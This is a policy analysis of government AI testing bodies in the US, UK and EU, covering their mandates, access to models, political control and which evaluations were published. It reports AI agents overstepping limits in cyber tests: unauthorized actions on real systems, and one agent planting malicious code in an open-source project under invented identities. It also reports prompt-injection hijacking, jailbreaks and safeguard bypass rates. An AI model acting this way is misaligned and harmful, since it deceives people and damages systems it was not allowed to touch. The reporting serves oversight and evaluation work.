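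OpenAI was more explicit the following March, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, proposed a voluntary arrangement in which the government would get access and knowledge, and companies would get relief from state AI bills, of which he counted 781 so far that year. Companies would also get protection from some kinds of liability, safeguards for the information they shared, intelligence about threats, and an easier route to government contracts. The Commerce Department would oversee the arrangement, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute", and give companies a single "front door" to the government.

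Less than three months later, Lutnick gave the center a list of tasks that matched several of Lehane's suggestions, including the single point of contact and the search for backdoors in foreign systems. The resemblance makes it likely that at least one of the tested companies was pleased with the mandate. It doesn't prove that OpenAI shaped the mandate, because CIO Dive reported that the White House had received more than 10,000 comments.

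Lehane's proposal is the best evidence that companies value a promoter, but it doesn't show that they require one before agreeing to testing. OpenAI had already agreed to testing more than six months earlier. The center also could not deliver the main thing Lehane asked for, because overriding state laws takes an act of Congress, as he acknowledged.

Companies also want technical help that has nothing to do with promotion. Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed the 2024 agreement because of the institute's expertise, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Anthropic also worked voluntarily with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, on a classifier to detect nuclear misuse. It had already begun using the classifier on real conversations when it published *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through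 public-private partnership*. The nuclear agency has classified knowledge that AI companies can't get elsewhere, even though it does not exist to help them sell their products.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has no task of promoting AI and can't award contracts or lobby foreign governments. Even so, Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names it as an outside tester alongside the British and American institutes. After disclosing in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, Anthropic said it planned to work with METR on an independent review. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 before its release in 2025, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report.

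A company can benefit from inviting a tester it doesn't control. OpenAI wrote that analysis by outside experts builds trust in its systems. Approval from a tester that also promotes AI builds less trust, so the commercial interest that leads companies to cooperate can also lead them to prefer a tester with no stake in their success.

The 2025 tests were productive because testers told the companies about flaws privately, kept in close touch with their engineers and gave them time to make repairs. Independent security researchers do much the same when they report a bug to a software company before publishing it. A tester can cooperate in this way without any official duty to help the industry grow.

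### How Britain gained access and then lost some of it

UK AISI's experience shows that cooperation takes time. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most had still not given the institute that kind of access. By June the institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and a year after that it was reading the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors. Ministers had hoped from the start that the institute's work would increase AI adoption, so this hope can't explain why access improved in 2024. The institute's growing staff and technical reputation are more likely causes.

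The improvement reversed in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to submit its newest model for testing (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). It was reportedly the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Two weeks later, there were reports that the institute would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which Kelly (2026) described in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* as Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

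Defenders of partnership could fairly cite the timing of Anthropic's decision to withhold its next model from UK AISI. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, pointed out that the decision came only weeks after the institute reported 19 unauthorized actions during its cyber tests. These occurred in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of them involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. If Anthropic was punishing the institute for publishing these results, then a tester that embarrasses companies will lose access to their models, as the defenders predict.

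Anthropic might well have kept its next model back for a while because it feared another incident, a more innocent explanation that fits the same facts. The institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and turned off the company's cyber safeguards. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls had contributed to the earlier incident, paused some outside cyber tests and tightened its monitoring. American restrictions are a third possible explanation, since only selected US organizations could use Mythos 5.1, though Ticong noted that the British had tested Mythos 5 under similar restrictions. OpenAI's reported refusal suggests a shared cause, which would count against a simple grudge on Anthropic's part.

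The Cabinet Office said that the institute was still collaborating closely with companies, including Anthropic. The institute had spent more than a year helping both companies repair their safeguards, but neither these friendly relations nor its aim of encouraging adoption prevented the refusals, whatever their cause. A cooperative manner may be necessary for voluntary access, but it isn't sufficient.

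### Access by legal power

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, does not depend on goodwill in the same way. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a model's developer. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can require access to the model through a programming interface, and even to its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

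These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' own duties began. Four months is too short a time to show whether legal power yields as much as partnership, but there are reasons to expect it to yield something different. The act governs models that companies put on the European market, so the office has less power over a model still in development in San Francisco. And while a regulator can compel a company to provide an interface, it would struggle to compel the kind of help that OpenAI gave British testers, such as custom test configurations based on what they had found.

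One clear advantage of legal power is that a company can't withdraw access because it dislikes a report. The British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, feared that Britain would lose foreign technology if it legislated alone, but a company would give up far more by leaving the whole European market than by leaving Britain.

| Tester | Promotional task | Basis of access | What companies have provided |
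|---|---|---|---|
| US center | General support for innovation at first; explicit mandate since June 2025 | Voluntary agreements | Models from OpenAI and Anthropic under 2024 agreements; new agreements with three more companies in May 2026 |
| UK AISI | Encouraging adoption by making AI safer | Voluntary agreements | Little before release in early 2024; deep access in 2025; refusals in September 2026 |
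| METR | None | Voluntary agreements | Pre-release access to some models, with terms that vary by project |
| EU AI Office | Encouraging trustworthy AI in Europe, alongside regulation | Law, with fines | Enforcement powers too recent for a fair comparison |

The four bodies differ in size, nationality and expertise, so comparing them can't settle how much a promotion mandate contributes. But companies have opened their models to one of them, METR, which isn't a promoter of AI, so promotion isn't a condition of access. A promoter may still get more models or deeper access than it otherwise would.

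### The new agreements of May 2026

Supporters of that weaker claim can point out that only two companies had announced agreements with the old institute before the change of mission. Google, Microsoft and xAI then signed agreements with CAISI, and the first two companies accepted revised terms. The three new companies might have found it easier to trust a center whose official tasks included helping them.

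The order of events fits this explanation, but 11 months passed between the new mandate and the new agreements, and much else changed in that time. Models grew more capable and potentially more dangerous, which gave the companies more reason to want expert help and the government more reason to ask for access. The center also had another year of work to show the companies.

The companies may also have been trying to avoid stricter government control. Axios noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering an executive order on cybersecurity and pre-clearance, meaning government approval of new models before release. Negotiations on the three agreements must have begun before those reports, but the companies may have known what officials were discussing. Accepting voluntary tests would have been a sensible way to argue that compulsory ones were unnecessary.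 In that case, the companies agreed because of the threat of enforcement power, and the promotion mandate may have contributed nothing.

The defenders would have a strong case if Google, Microsoft or xAI had refused an agreement with the old institute and then cited the new mission as a reason to sign. NIST did not report any such change of mind when it announced the agreements. Comparing the texts of the 2024 and 2026 agreements might also help, by showing whether the companies gave more access under the new mission or only obtained better terms.

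The mandate may also have preserved access by keeping the center open. Washington AI Network described the June 2025 announcement as the closure of the Biden administration's institute. According to Axios, observers had expected the center to turn from safety to accelerating AI, yet it continued to test models. An administration suspicious of AI safety might not have kept the staff and the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic without a new name and a promise to "enhance U.S. innovation." This is hard to prove, but it is at least as plausible as the idea that the companies insisted that the center promote AI. If so, the mandate protected the center from politicians, who could still withdraw that protection.

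## The case that political control and weak legal footing matter more

If politicians can protect the center one year and abandon it the next, their power over it may matter more than the wording of its mission. People who take this third position ask who can dismiss the center's director, who sets its budget and who approves its reports.

The US center has no statute of its own. No law gives its director a fixed term or requires anyone to publish its findings. Its promotion mandate has equally weak legal support, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued it as a departmental statement and a successor could replace it the same way. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave the center more tasks, but IFP, a Washington think tank that estimated their cost, noted that the plan only lists what agencies "should" do.

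Transformer made the fullest version of this argument in July 2026. It described a center with strong technical staff, but said nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies was legally required to listen to them. It argued that writing the center's role into law would "at least help insulate it from political influence". In June, the House Science Committee had voted unanimously for such a bill, according to Roll Call (2026).

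One of the center's written tasks shows how little a mission statement can guarantee. The Action Plan asked the center to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". In August 2026, Representative Ro Khanna asked Lutnick why the center had reportedly stopped publishing such findings (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). A tester that wants to help American companies would gladly do this task, and so would one that cares only about security. If publication did stop, neither motive was enough to prevent it.

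### The leadership changes of 2026

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to direct the center. The White House removed him after four days, according to Transformer. Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a slightly different account based on unnamed sources, in which Burns was still completing his onboarding when the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. On the record, a department spokesman said only that Fall would be the next director and praised his "scientific leadership". An unnamed official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

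The reason for the change is less certain. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk".

There was also a reasonable argument against appointing Burns, because he would have overseen tests of his former employer's models. But the department did not give that reason, and a conflict of interest can be handled in milder ways. Ian Hogarth, now chair of the British institute he helped to found, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

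Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed this on the record and named Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, as acting director of the center. It gave no reason, and President Trump's spokesperson declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an unnamed Commerce official who said the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary. That may be true, but the department's spokesman did not mention it in April.

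Khanna wrote in his letter, citing public reporting, that the White House "abruptly ousted" both men. The evidence for this is much better for Burns than for Fall. Earlier in the same letter, Khanna wrote that Fall had resigned. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks of Fall's departure, but ABC News reported in November that the center still had none. Raman was running both the center and NIST.

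### The White House reporting line

In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

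The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November relied on two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. They said the White House arrangement was informal and that center officials had only recently been asked to report there. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department has publicly announced the arrangement, and no named official has confirmed that the three people moved. But the two accounts are consistent, and the first came partly from a White House official who was defending the plan, so the White House probably did seek more direct control of the center. Critics feared it did so to soften findings, but neither account contains direct evidence of that.

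An informal arrangement is harder to scrutinize than a formal transfer, which would leave an order that Congress could ask to see. If staff remain in the Commerce Department on paper but take instructions from the White House, outsiders can't tell who approved a report or held it back.

The White House's own AI bodies don't necessarily have a firmer legal basis. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the new force has no statutory authority.

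### Money and staff

Press comparisons of the American and British budgets give different ratios because they include different funding. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026. The center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to government technology. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) announced the loan under the Biden administration. IFP counted half the loan in fiscal 2025 and half in fiscal 2026, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million.

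The AI Security Institute's £66 million a year is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used.

| What the comparison counts | UK | US | UK funding as a multiple of US funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, US appropriation only | $88 million | $10 million | 8.8 |
| One year, US appropriation plus half the loan | $88 million | $15 million | 5.9 |
| Total UK backing against one US year | $480 million | $10 million | 48 |

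ABC News's figure of "about one-eighth" roughly matches the first row, and Transformer's "almost six times" matches the second row. The New York Times printed both numbers in the last row, but dividing one by the other would be misleading because the British sum covers several years.

The staffing gap is smaller. The institute's former parent ministry, DSIT (2026), counted more than 100 technical staff there, and Transformer put the British workforce at over three times the American one. Together, these figures suggest that the US center has about 30 people. Its output looks respectable for its size. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, while DSIT reported that the British institute had tested more than 30 models. However, the two counts use different units, and one thorough test can take more work than several quick ones.

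Whoever controls this money can quietly weaken the center. In the explanatory statement for the 2026 spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, lawmakers wanted "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but "up to" $10 million for the center. The $10 million is a maximum, so officials could spend less on the center and still follow those instructions. They could also spend more, since IFP found that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over most of a $1.1 billion research account.

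The budget isn't good evidence of a plan to undermine the center, however. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, nearly double what the center had. That is less than the $84 million IFP thought the center needed to carry out all its tasks under the Action Plan, but a president who wanted it to fail would be unlikely to ask for an increase.

A small budget can also cause failures that look like leniency from an agency with a mandate to promote AI. IFP complained that policymakers rarely get briefings on advanced AI because there are too few experts, and that the briefings they do get are "high-level and sanitized". Someone who knew only that a briefing was bland could easily suspect that it was meant to protect the industry.

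### The case for being close to the White House

Some people argue that the move toward the White House could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, ABC News reported. The center had recently lacked anyone powerful who would act on its findings.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable and Mythos, which led to their removal from service. Amazon had raised safety concerns about the models with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The government's testing center is part of the Commerce Department, and its staff had apparently tested one of the models days earlier. But Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little influence, and that the decision resulted from a struggle among officials and business leaders with access to the president.

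According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, Anthropic said the center's researchers had tested both its earlier and its newer safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the company reported their view accurately, the department restricted the models even though its own experts thought well of the safeguards. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks. Testers who worked alongside the president's advisers might at least have been able to give their view before the order went out.

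Britain's experience supports this argument. Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. Transformer judged that the institute had more influence across its government than the center had in Washington. The institute also kept publishing. The New York Times reported that it released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, although it keeps much of its other research private.

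Yet the British institute's legal position is no stronger. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025, ministers did not promise it statutory powers, according to Parallel Parliament. Kyle had renamed it that February by announcing the change at a security conference, and he wrote to the relevant committee chair ten days later. British ministers could probably silence the institute about as easily as American officials could silence the center, but so far they have chosen not to.

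A statute might not have saved the center either. Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency by statute in 2018, but the Trump administration has since cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. A law that only named the center and listed its tasks would make it harder to abolish, but the president could still replace its director and hold back its reports. The third position's argument about political control is therefore stronger than its argument about the missing statute, unless the statute would also limit political control.

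### Whether this is a rival to the critics' argument

The officials who control the center also promote AI. The White House declares on the home page of *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and that it intends to win. NIST's mission, which the House Science Committee (2026) quoted in a hearing document, begins with the words "to promote U.S. innovation". If a White House official softened a report to help American companies win the race, the critics of promotion would be right about the harm and wrong only about its source, which would be the center's superiors rather than its list of tasks.

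The two positions differ more clearly over the remedy. If the Commerce Department deleted the promotional lines from the center's task list and changed nothing else, the critics would expect more candid reports, while people who blame political control would expect no improvement. If Congress instead left those lines in place but gave the director a fixed term and the right to publish, people who blame political control would expect candor, but the critics would still expect the staff to settle close calls in the industry's favor. Neither change has happened at the US center.

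The events of 2026 weaken the critics' argument that a promotion mandate gives superiors a proper-sounding excuse to interfere. Officials explained their actions by a new direction, a temporary appointment and problems of coordination. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials told the center in June to pause its public reports while the government carried out an executive order. None of these explanations relies on the center's promotion mandate. Officials who can replace a director within days don't need such an excuse, though it might still help them in a private argument over a paragraph.

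### How to tell the motives apart

Promoting the industry is only one reason officials might want political control of a tester. They might also want to keep dangerous information secret or win a fight with other officials. Any of these motives could lead them to withhold a report, so the evidence for one motive over another has to come from the pattern of what they withhold.

If officials are protecting the industry, they should hold back bad findings about American models more often than good ones, and drafts of published reports should show alarming passages becoming milder without any change in the data. Officials concerned with security would instead remove hazardous details whichever country's model was involved, give the full report to people with clearance and, where possible, release a safe summary. The government did have a security program to carry out, since the June order assigned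 the cybersecurity agency, the Treasury and the National Security Agency to design classified tests.

In a factional fight, the content of a report would matter less than who controlled it and which company it concerned. The rules would tend to change when officials gained or lost influence. Axios described such a fight in June, in which Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

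The reported reason for Burns's removal fits the factional explanation best. The export controls also fit it to some extent, because a government that wanted only to help American AI would not have forced an American company's best models offline. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official said, "Our number one priority is innovation but our hands were tied." But factional and promotional motives can overlap. Transformer reported that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pressed for terms friendlier to industry during the same dispute.

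The pause in publication is harder to interpret. Senator Budd (2026) argued that more of the center's research would strengthen America's competitive position, and he cited its report on the shortcomings of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A promoter would presumably want more reports like that one. But stopping only the reports on American models would have been conspicuous, so a promoter who feared such a report might have preferred to stop them all.

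A dated list of completed evaluations would help settle the matter, as would the drafts and the messages in which officials approved or refused publication. The most useful comparison would be between two American companies whose models had similar flaws, one in favor with the White House and the other out of favor. Officials who wanted to promote the industry would go easy on both companies, while those acting out of political loyalty would go easy only on the favored one. Officials concerned with security would treat both alike and withhold only what was dangerous to publish.

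## Which findings the US center has published and which it has withheld

Outsiders can't yet compare how the center treats favored and unfavored American companies, because it appears to have published no full report on an American model since 2024. From November 2024 to September 2026 it published eight evaluations of AI models, the first two on American models and the other six on Chinese ones.

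| Published | Model | Developer | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version (with the UK institute) | Anthropic | US |
| December 2024 | o1 (with the UK institute) | OpenAI | US |
| 30 September 2025 | Several models, including V3.1 | DeepSeek | China |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | China |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China |
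| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Moonshot AI | China |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China |

The dates of the two DeepSeek reports come from footnotes in a letter that Senator Budd's office released. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) gives the date of the last report.

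The center published all six of its evaluations of Chinese models after June 2025, when it received its mandate to promote AI. The closest it has come since then to publishing an evaluation of an American model is a brief notice in September 2025 that referred readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. NIST's news list for the center fits this pattern, but it omits the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, so it could also omit an American one. That seems unlikely, because the only reports Budd cited when he argued for more publication were the two on DeepSeek.

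By 5 May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations and had published five of the eight in the table, or less than an eighth of the total. The share may be lower, because NIST gave the total just after describing its agreements with developers and referred to "such evaluations". The total may therefore cover only work done under agreements, which downloadable Chinese models don't require. In that case, the public has seen full reports on two of more than 40 evaluations, both from 2024. Both fractions are approximate, because NIST did not define an evaluation and one report can cover several models.

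The center could have legitimate reasons for publishing a low share of its results. Some of the tested models were still unreleased in May, and a report on one of them would have exposed a company's plans. Other results may have gone to federal buyers, since the center has agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI before agencies buy it.

### What the center has disclosed about American models

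CAISI's reports on Chinese models include American models as comparisons. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
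| PortBench: rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. Mythos Preview scored well over twice as high as the best Chinese model the center had tested.

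Reports on Chinese models can also show how capable American models are at cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with American models on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. In earlier tests, four publicly released closed models had completed the whole attack, the most reliable of them in seven out of ten attempts.

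The center has published much less detail about American safeguards. It reported that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It also reported that American models answered fewer sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2 did. That comparison favors the American models, but it doesn't show how an attacker got past their safeguards, how long it took or whether the company fixed the problem. The center had that kind of information about ChatGPT Agent in 2025, but it was OpenAI that published the details.

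### The halt of June 2026

The government began removing information about the center's work a few weeks before the halt. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By the following Monday the link to the announcement led to an error message, and it later redirected to the center's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal, and The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* reported that the three companies had not commented on it publicly.

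Deleting the announcement hid little, because reporters had already covered it and it never contained the text of the agreements. But it did mention more than 40 evaluations, a figure that lets outsiders estimate how much the center has withheld.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to the summary in Budd's letter, the order told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. They would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director would judge when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

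The order also called for a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly set the period at 90 days. The Commerce secretary, who oversees the center, was not among the three officials Budd listed. Gizmodo, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group the work the center was already doing.

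The Journal's 9 June report is the main source for the halt. Its unnamed sources said that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who told the center to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The center would keep testing models and working with other agencies.

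White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied this. She told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

The security concern seems reasonable. If the center reported that a certain model was unusually good at turning browser flaws into working attacks, criminals would know which model to try. But browser maintainers would also know to fix flaws quickly. The order left it mainly to an intelligence agency to decide whether to share such findings.

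Two members of Congress objected in writing, for different reasons. Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June. He supported the order's security aims and wanted the NSA and the center to work together. He argued for continued publication partly because, he said, the center's DeepSeek findings had helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". He did not ask for reports on the dangers of American models, so a return to publishing only about Chinese models would have met most of his request.

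Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. He asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September why officials had removed the center's directors, taken down the documentation about the agreements and blocked the center from publishing its assessments. The last complaint appears to have been out of date, because the letter, which the committee's Democrats published, also quotes findings on Kimi K3 that the center had published three weeks earlier.

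### What came out after the halt

The center finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, a month after the Journal's story, and released it on 17 July, according to CAISI (2026). The full document is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value "as of July 17", so someone was still editing it on the day of its release.

The Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later, a week after the model's release and just before Moonshot was due to let people download it. The GLM-5.3 assessment came in September.

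Nobody could detect the halt from the report dates alone. Eleven weeks passed between the reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but the previous winter, when no one had reported a ban, the center went 20 weeks without publishing a model evaluation. After the halt, it published three evaluations in two months, as many as in the first full year of its promotion mandate.

It also published two documents on good practice. One covers preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and testing. The other is a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains by using a model, and is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Both use the term "Super Intelligence", so they date from after the autumn renaming.

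The center was therefore publishing after mid-July, so the halt was either temporary or never applied to every kind of report. For American models, the halt made no difference that the public could see, because the center had already gone about 18 months without publishing a full report on one. The halt may have stopped a report in preparation, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

The rules for testing American models, which the White House finalized in August, are still secret. The Office of the National Cyber Director sent the Protect Democracy Project a letter refusing to hand over key documents about them, according to The Information. Cairncross, who runs that office, was also reportedly one of the officials who ordered the halt.

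Outsiders can't tell why the center has stayed silent without seeing the framework's rules. The framework may forbid public reports on any American model, in which case the silence isn't evidence of what the testers found. Or officials may decide case by case and may be holding back the bad results, which would be selective publication in the strict sense.

### Competing explanations for the pattern

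The simplest explanation is that the AI Action Plan directed the center to publish findings on China. The plan came out in July 2025, and the first DeepSeek report followed two months later.

This explains the reports that exist, but not the missing ones. The center's task list also covers American models, and the plan did not require the center to stay silent about them. Still, a small staff with only one explicit order to publish might have put off everything else.

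If the secret terms of the testing agreements let a company block a report, that could explain why the missing reports are the ones on American models. The terms did not prevent publication in 2024, but the center has since renegotiated them.

The agreements still don't prevent all publication. The center measured the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 using versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get, and then published the scores. The companies may have agreed to this because their scores looked good beside a Chinese model's. If so, the agreements allow some publication, and someone is choosing which results to publish.

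Security concerns could also produce a pattern that looks like favoritism. The reports on Chinese models all concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An attacker can test GLM-5.2 directly, so a public report reveals little. Mythos Preview was available only to selected organizations, and a detailed account of its strengths and weaknesses might have helped someone misuse or steal it.

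But the center did publish its score on building browser attacks, and the British institute published findings on Mythos within a week of its announcement. Fear of attackers might justify leaving out details, but it is a weaker reason for publishing no summary at all.

OpenAI's gpt-oss helps separate these explanations because it is an American open-weight model, which both the center and attackers could download as freely as a Chinese one. CAISI used it as a comparison when evaluating Kimi K2 Thinking. gpt-oss did better on one cyber test (49.5 against 40.0) and worse on the other (42.2 against 50.5). In its first month, people downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking less than 5% as often as they had downloaded gpt-oss.

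An interest in foreign competition would give the center a reason to write a report on Kimi K2 Thinking and none on gpt-oss, while confidentiality and security give it little reason to do so. That interest could have come from the promotion mandate or from the Action Plan. This is a single case, though, and the center may have seen less need to examine gpt-oss because it already worked with the developer.

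American companies can use what the center publishes. Twelve days after the GLM-5.3 assessment, Fasano and colleagues cited it in a post about their own tests. They reported that simple techniques had bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but had failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The warning may be sound, but it also advertises Anthropic's models.

Promotion alone does not easily explain how the center has handled censorship, however. In December 2025 the center reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was "highly censored in Chinese", where its answers agreed with about 26% of the party talking points in the test. A tester that wanted to steer customers toward American products would keep publishing such results. But the GLM-5.2 report covers general ability, cyberattacks, security and safeguards and has no section on censorship, which is consistent with Khanna's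 complaint.

The Kimi K3 assessment is weaker evidence of a change, because the two institutes said the way the model was hosted had limited them to a few cyber tests. The center may also have moved its few specialists to cybersecurity after Mythos, or officials may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, but no one has confirmed either reason. The censorship results were less useful to American companies than they sound, since Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with only 7% of the talking points in English.

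A center trying to promote American AI would also have had good news to share, such as the researchers' reported praise for Anthropic's safeguards. It might have kept quiet because praising one company's model would make readers wonder about the models it didn't mention, but the lack of a published document is weak evidence of that motive.

The timing also suggests that the mandate alone is not to blame. After the o1 report of December 2024, the center appears to have published no evaluation of any American model in the first five months of 2025, before Lutnick changed its mission. Two reports are too few to establish a normal pace, so the gap may mean little. But the gap began before the mandate to promote AI, and the change of administration that January is at least as likely to have caused it.

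## How the US center framed its reports on Chinese models

Nearly everything the center has published in full since mid-2025 concerns Chinese models, so outsiders can best judge its framing from those reports. A September 2025 report on the developer DeepSeek included a boast from the Commerce Secretary near the top. A May 2026 report on DeepSeek had no boast, but its estimate that the developer lagged by eight months started a dispute about how the center had calculated the gap.

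### The September 2025 report

In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones that the center had built with universities and federal agencies.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

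The gap was wider on security. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to obey hostile instructions hidden in what they read. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

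The second paragraph of the release quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He added that this weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted."

The testers were more careful in the full report. MeriTalk quoted their disclaimer that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and their warning that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

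### What the tests supported

Ten weeks later, CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking included scores on eight tests for most of the same models. Those scores show how much Lutnick's "American AI" depended on one American model.

| Test (score in %) | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
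| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
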